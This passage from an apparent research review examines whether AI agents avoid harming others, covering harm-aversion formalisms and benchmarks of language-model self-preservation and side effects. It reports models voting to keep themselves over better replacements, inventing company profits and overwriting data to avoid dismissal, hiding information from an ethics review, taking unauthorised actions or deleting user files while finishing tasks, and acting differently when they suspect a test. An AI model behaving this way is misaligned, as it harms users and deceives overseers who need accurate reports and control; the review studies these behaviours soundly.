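Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to get such estimates from the agent's own experience. Their agent estimates how good another creature's position would be for itself if the two swapped places. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. The more selfish robots injured the cat more often, which also helped them survive because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting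 it.

The robot's experience was a good guide to the cat's because collisions hurt both of them. But a machine that imagined itself in a resident's place, drinking the solvent in the town's water, would expect no injury, because the solvent doesn't damage machines. This kind of empathy works best for harms that the machine can also suffer, and it misses harms that affect only humans.

Later researchers have mixed the two approaches. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each step with doing nothing, as AUP does, but penalises only changes for the worse. It combines this penalty with concern for others.

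Under all of these methods, a big enough gain for the agent can still outweigh a harm to people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* instead requires every action to treat the people it affects acceptably, and the agent uses its objective only to choose among the actions that remain. The paper contrasts this with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance.

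If the agent at the plant were required to keep the chance of poisoning the town to at most one in a million, it would have to test for 11.5 days, however little it cared about the residents. But it would have to rely on its own estimate of the risk, so if it wrongly believed the chance was already below one in a million, it would do no testing.

### Is causing harm worse than failing to help?

An agent that counted people's losses in full might still act in a way that most doctors would reject. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 80 percent of patients alive, but 10 percent of those given the second treatment are killed by it when they would have lived without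 it.

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is the amount by which the person ends up worse off, and zero if they end up no worse off. Benefit is the reverse. With U for how well off the person is, they prove that

expected U of the action − expected U of the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

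An action that adds the same amount to benefit and harm leaves expected utility unchanged. In this sense, an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, even if it cares only about the patient. This indifference is much weaker than giving people's losses no weight, because the agent still minds if a patient dies, and minds equally whether or not its own treatment was the cause.

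Richens and colleagues propose maximising U − λh instead, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's "harm aversion". (This λ is unrelated to the one in AUP.) With λ at 9, the agent will cause one more unit of harm only for at least ten more units of benefit. They tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced harm by 90 percent and the benefit of treatment by only 2 percent.

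Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. In another of their examples, an AI manages an investment for a woman named Alice and can add a guaranteed $10 to her return. A risk-averse AI never does this, because adding $10 leaves her exposed to the market's ups and downs. It may cancel her investment instead. A harm-averse AI never reduces her expected return, because it doesn't count losses she would have had anyway as harm it caused.

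Richens and colleagues also prove that no goal that depends only on actions and their actual outcomes can be reliably harm-averse. For any such goal, under mild conditions, some possible change in the world would lead an agent pursuing it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining.

At the plant, harm aversion would strengthen any concern the agent already had. If the default is to keep the old process, all of the town's loss from poisoned wells counts as harm, and the agent's weight on that loss rises from w to w(1 + λ). With w at 0.001 and λ at 99, the agent would behave as if w were 0.1. It would test for 9.2 days instead of 4.6, and the expected human loss would fall from 1,000 to 10. If w were 0, harm aversion on the town's behalf would have no effect, because w(1 + λ) would also be 0.

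Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparisons of this kind can rank options in a circle. In their invented example, at least half of tuberculosis patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who kept switching to whichever treatment harmed fewer patients could end up with one worse than doing nothing. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes.

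This objection is weaker against the formula that Richens and colleagues use, which counts how much worse off each person is and compares every option with the same default. Each option then gets a single score, so the ranking can't go in a circle. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch and Imai (2026) also defend preferences about what would have happened otherwise. They show that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice once each outcome includes the results of the actions the agent did not take.

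The choice of default remains a problem. If solvent is already leaking when the agent takes over the plant, and the default is to carry on as before, letting the leak continue does not count as harm.

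## What do tests of present AI agents show about care for themselves and for others?

Researchers have begun to measure how real AI agents behave when they can protect themselves or someone else. Nearly all of these agents are language models. They receive a written description of a situation, called a prompt, and reply with an action.

A direct test of the argument would measure care for itself and care for others in the same agent. The agent would face one danger to its own goals and another to bystanders, equally likely and equally easy to check for, without being told to look for either. If it checked only for the danger to its own goals, it would be behaving like the agent at the plant. Most existing tests cover only part of this. Some show the agent both kinds of loss and tell it what it must give up to avoid each. Others leave the agent to notice a harm to people but include no matching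 danger to the agent.

### Do agents protect themselves?

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Each model decided every case twice, once when told it was the system already in use and once when told it was the proposed replacement. Both versions of a case gave the same performance scores, and the replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

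A model that judged only by the scores would give the same answer in both roles. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of 1,000 cases in which a model voted to keep the old system when it was in the role of the old system, and to install the new one when it was in the role of the new one. The table gives the rates for nine of the models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, Google makes Gemini, Alibaba makes Qwen and xAI makes Grok.

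| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 76.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 percent. They often brought up switching costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

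It can be sensible to keep a working system when the gain from replacing it is small, so Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge as outsiders. In that role, the models often kept the old system when the gain was small and chose the replacement as the gain grew. They answered similarly when they were the new system. The models with the highest rates departed from their outsider answers mainly when they were the system facing replacement.

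This could still be role-playing, since telling a model at the start of a prompt that it is the system in use invites it to argue for that system. A low rate is also hard to interpret. In a further test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any challenger replace it, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues point out that it may simply defer to challengers.

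One result fits the view that agents preserve themselves as a means to their goals, and so have less to lose if a successor will carry on their work. When the prompt described the new system as a further-trained version of the old one, the rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent for Qwen3 30B Instruct and from 33.2 to 16.7 percent for a sister model that reasons at length before answering. But the models may only have inferred that switching to a similar system was less risky.

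Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested how agents respond to physical danger in a simulated world where an agent dies when its energy runs out. They told each agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version of the task and crossed poisoned ground in the other, where they warned in the prompt that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon.

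GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same drop. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every trial, even when the path was poisoned.

An agent that wants only the treasure could be acting in its own interest by going ahead, because it has no use for its life afterwards. But the three models that always went ahead moved only about seven steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. If so, they protected neither themselves nor their goal. All the compliance rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials. The models are also old now, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

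Agents don't always protect their finished work either. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that, on a set of 365 tasks, agents who were falsely told that their correct work was wrong damaged it in up to 60 percent of runs. They damaged work they had just completed more often than work backed by saved evidence. Stronger models often found evidence that the work was right and then damaged it anyway. An agent that cared mainly about the result would have defended it, so these agents may have been trying mainly to satisfy the person complaining. If so, the finding is better evidence of what they were trying to do than of how cautious they are.

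### What will an agent pay to spare an animal?

The test closest to the argument is a farming game, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which language models run a pair of tractors to harvest corn. The tractors steer themselves, but when something blocks the way, they stop and the model chooses what to do. Driving over a rock dents the tractor and wastes 10 units of fuel. Driving over an animal or a hay bale does neither. Going around usually takes 2 units, and the game shows the model this amount before it chooses. A tank held 208 units in one example, and no crew ran out of fuel, so a crew could spare the animals and still bring in its harvest.

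Brazilek and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions, neither of which mentions animals. In one, the crew's score depends on its harvest and its teamwork. The other adds a third criterion, whether the model conducts itself as a moral agent, without defining "moral". Each model played 30 shifts under each set. The table shows how often eight of the nine models drove over an animal that was in the way.

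| Model | With the moral criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 percent with the moral criterion. Its runs without the criterion are not comparable because its reasoning mode didn't switch on.

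With the moral criterion, no model hit more than 1 percent of the rocks in its way. Without it, most models still used 2 units of fuel to avoid losing 10, but would not use 2 units to save an animal. This resembles how the agent at the plant treats the vapour and the solvent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature when it had the criterion, but at the same spot without the criterion it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

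The test differs from the argument in two important ways. The models knew they would kill the animal, so they accepted the harm rather than causing it by accident. They were also instructed to care about the tractor, though not about animals. They were told that rocks were worth steering around, that the tractor would flatten anything else without penalty, and that the crew should not waste fuel. Brazilek and colleagues used the rocks to check that each model understood the game, and left out one set of runs in which a model failed this check. The rocks therefore show that the models could act on a stated penalty, but not that they would have looked for dangers to the tractor on their own.

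Under the moral criterion, some models became less willing to spare animals as going around them took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17 percent of the animals when going around took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 percent when it took 8. An agent that valued an animal's life at a fixed amount of fuel would always go around when that took less than the fixed amount and never when it took more. Sonnet 5's gradual rise suggests that its valuation varied from one encounter to the next, perhaps partly because a fresh copy of the model made each decision with no memory of earlier choices.

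All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farm's property. If so, killing a pig was to some extent a shared harm, unlike killing an opossum. But the instructions didn't say who owned the animals, and a farmer might also regard an opossum as a pest.

The crews could also steal corn from a neighbour's field, which was closer to the barn, and every model took some. The moral criterion sharply reduced the killing in most of the models, but had no significant effect on the stealing. Brazilek and colleagues think this is because the game stopped and presented a choice when an animal blocked the way, but listed the neighbour's corn among the other crops without presenting the theft as a moral decision. If they are right, a general instruction to be moral did little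 about a harm that nobody pointed out, even though it was in plain view. Solvent in the groundwater would be harder to notice, because an agent would have to look for it.

The results also depended on details of the instructions that had nothing to do with animals. A section left over from an earlier version of the game contained four points about driving, such as how much fuel each move takes. When Brazilek and colleagues removed it, Sonnet 5's rate under the moral criterion fell from 17.8 to about 3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7 to about 4 percent. Replacing it with a passage of the same length about things like the weather did not bring the rates back up. With the driving points included, Gemini reasoned more like a driver following the machine's rules. An AI that ran a chemical plant would probably work under many pages of such rules.

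Harvesting machines routinely kill small animals, and a model that has read about farming may regard that as normal, so these rates don't measure how much weight the models give to people.

### When saving itself would hurt somebody else

Other tests make an agent choose between its own survival and people's interests. Herrador's PacifAIst (2025) is a benchmark of single questions about such conflicts. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned PacifAIst's scenarios into 150 multi-step episodes. In one, pressure is building at an industrial site with workers still inside, and the AI in charge can prevent an explosion only by diverting power, which would permanently destroy its own system.

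In episodes like this, the models put people first about 75 to 90 percent of the time. They did much worse when they could protect themselves by deceiving people with little risk of discovery. For example, an AI facing an ethics review could hide information that would lead to its replacement. In these episodes, GPT-5 put people first most often, about 62 percent of the time when it also received video, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only about 10 percent of the time. Failures came after about five steps on average, so a single-question test could have missed many of them. GPT-5 also judged whether each agent, including itself, had put people first.

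The gap is relevant to accidents because the workers were in immediate and obvious danger, while the harm from deceiving a reviewer was indirect, like the harm from poison that reaches a town's wells months later.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a simulation in which each needed one unit of power a turn for 13 turns. They could draw power from a shared battery or from a grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt said that using the grid was forbidden and directly harmed people. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. In the version with the least power, the four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 31.3 times per simulation, although equal shares of the battery would have kept all four alive.

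Survival can't fully explain this, because the same model used the grid 19.7 times in the version with the most power, where every agent started with enough to last all 13 turns. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried adding a message after each use of the grid that described the agent as feeling guilty, and one after cooperation that described it as feeling satisfied. In the version with the least power, these messages cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from about 69 to 15 times per 100 turns. The agents may have been hoarding power, or following the latest text in the prompt. All eleven models in the study are now old.

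Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with little energy and no outside source of more. The prompt said that agents could share energy or kill another agent to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt also said "You are a player in a simulation game". Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without that sentence. None of the Claude models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared.

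GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials when it had not been told that this was a game, and in one of six when it had. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. But a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The victims were also other agents, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o would treat people.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models report a company's yearly profits and told them that repeated losses would get them dismissed. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each invented a profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3 235B did so in two. Some also overwrote the original data.

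The assigned task also suffered in these runs, because the company wanted accurate reports. The models gave up the task to keep the job, whereas an AI with instrumental self-preservation protects itself so that it can do its task.

Lu and colleagues built a broader test, SurvivalBench, with 1,000 scenarios in which an AI could either accept being shut down or save itself by harming society. They told 20 models to give two answers, one that users would see and an "inner" one that would stay hidden and guide the model's real actions. GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its public answers and 92.7 percent of its inner ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 1.5 percent of its public answers and 2.9 percent of its inner ones, but it refused to answer about a third of the questions.

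The inner answers are probably a poor measure of what a model would do. Asking for a secret thought that differs from the public one invites the model to invent a villain's thoughts, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to determine what a model really thinks. When they asked for a single answer, Qwen3 8B chose the harmful option 8.2 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent for its inner answers. Adding a few sentences about how important the model's mission was, and how useless it would be once shut down, raised the single-answer rate to 46.4 percent.

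Migliarini and colleagues also ran a version of their replacement test in which the old system was more likely to write malicious or insecure code, so keeping it would endanger others. Qwen3 30B Instruct's self-preservation rate stayed about the same, at 78.4 percent, but the rate for gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's smaller models, fell from 54.7 to 36.8 percent.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive. In one of them, Lynch and colleagues (2025) threatened 16 models with shutdown. The models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve their goals, and the models sometimes reasoned about the organisation's interests instead of their own. The review also notes that both studies tested only reactions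 to an acute threat, not prevention over a longer period. Caution about accidents is mostly prevention, so an agent that resists an announced shutdown might still fail to check for a hazard such as corrosive vapour.

### Damage done while finishing an ordinary task

Accidents are more likely to come from routine work than from an agent's choice about its own survival. In several recent tests, researchers give agents harmless requests and then check for damage that nobody asked for. The agents face no danger in these tests, but the results can show whether the damage also spoiled the task. If it did, an agent that cared only about its task would have had a reason to avoid it.

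*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and customer requests. Eleven models made one attempt at each task, and 15.2 percent of the attempts included an action the user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In a typical case, a user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal record of the incident.

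Some of the requests were deliberately ambiguous, such as one to forward "the" email when two emails fit. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time.

On clear tasks, 4.1 percent of the attempts that achieved the user's goal included an unauthorised action. The study's other figures imply a rate of about 35 percent for attempts that did not achieve it. An agent that answers the wrong email, for example, has acted without authorisation and also failed to send the right reply. About six in ten of the attempts with unauthorised actions on clear tasks were failures of this kind. A more capable agent would have reason to avoid such mistakes for the sake of its own task, which modestly supports the reassuring argument. In the other four in ten, the agent achieved the goal, so it would have lost nothing by taking the unauthorised action.

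*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for damage that agents cause while still completing the task. In one task, a user wants a script that appends one file's contents to another, but doesn't append them again if someone runs it twice. An agent solved this by emptying the first file after copying it. The second file came out right, but the first was now blank, which the user had never asked for.

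Four newer models completed 95.1 percent of the 150 tasks. In 58.2 percent of all attempts, they completed the task and also did the damage that the test was designed to detect.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and did the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary coding, because Chen and colleagues reworded existing tasks until a weaker agent both succeeded and did damage, then kept the best 150 of the 1,046 examples they found. The test therefore can't measure how often damage leaves a task intact, but it does show that more capable agents often do the same kinds of damage as weaker ones when their own task doesn't suffer. People checked a sample of 25 tasks and judged 21 to be fair tests, so a few of the supposed harms may not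 be harms.

The tests check only the files an agent leaves behind, so they don't show its reasons. The agent may have assumed that nobody needed the user's first file, or it may never have considered whether anyone did.

Another study suggests that agents often take more care if somebody asks them to. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' instructions left out something important, such as which Alice Smith should get access for a delivery. Another AI model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

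Telling the agents they could stop at any time raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they *must* stop in certain cases, such as when they could not rule out bad consequences, raised it by 0.40. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, and it stopped in 72 percent of the tasks. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, perhaps because the agents mostly gave up on tasks they would have done badly anyway.

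So these agents could have been safer with almost no loss of helpfulness, but many of them weren't until somebody told them when to stop, though they may have thought that stopping would fail the user. GPT-5 scored 1.8 before the instruction, much higher than the other models, which suggests that some newer models are more careful without being asked. The instruction barely affected Meta's Llama models.

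### Can these models stand in for an indifferent agent?

The stakes for the agent are fictional in all these tests. A language model loses nothing when a simulated tractor hits a rock, and it gains nothing by voting to keep a system it has been told is itself. An agent that avoids such losses is acting on a description of them. It might be more careful if it faced a real loss, or it might fail to recognise the loss because nobody had described it.

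Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that its shift was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19 to about 10 percent. It fell below 1 percent when they said that the treatment of animals would count towards its score. In the replacement test, the self-preservation rate of the Qwen model that reasons at length fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. The rate rose slightly for the related model without that reasoning.

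A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the farming game, DeepSeek V3.1 once reasoned that driving over an animal was probably fine because this was only a game. Brazilek and colleagues found that whether a model described the farm as a game did not predict whether it spared the animals. The measured rates could therefore be too low for some models and too high for others.

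A larger difficulty is that the argument concerns an agent that doesn't care about people, while developers train present models to be helpful and to avoid harming people. A test in which such a model sacrifices itself to save workers doesn't refute a claim about indifferent agents. If the model empties a user's file, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, a mistake that an agent that cares about people can also make.

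But the tests do cast doubt on the idea that a slight concern for people would be enough. The accident model treats w, the weight an AI puts on others' losses, as fixed. GPT-5.6 Terra, however, spared nearly every animal under one set of instructions and none under the other, as if the weight it put on an animal's life had dropped from well above the price of the fuel to almost nothing. If concern for people varied in the same way, an AI's conduct in one setting would be a poor guide to how carefully it would look for poison in another.

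The models' stated reasons add to this doubt. Under the moral criterion, they usually started from the score, asked what a moral agent would do, and then considered the animal. Brazilek and colleagues could not tell whether the criterion had reminded the models that animals matter or had only given them a score to earn. An agent indifferent to animals would also have spared them to earn that score.
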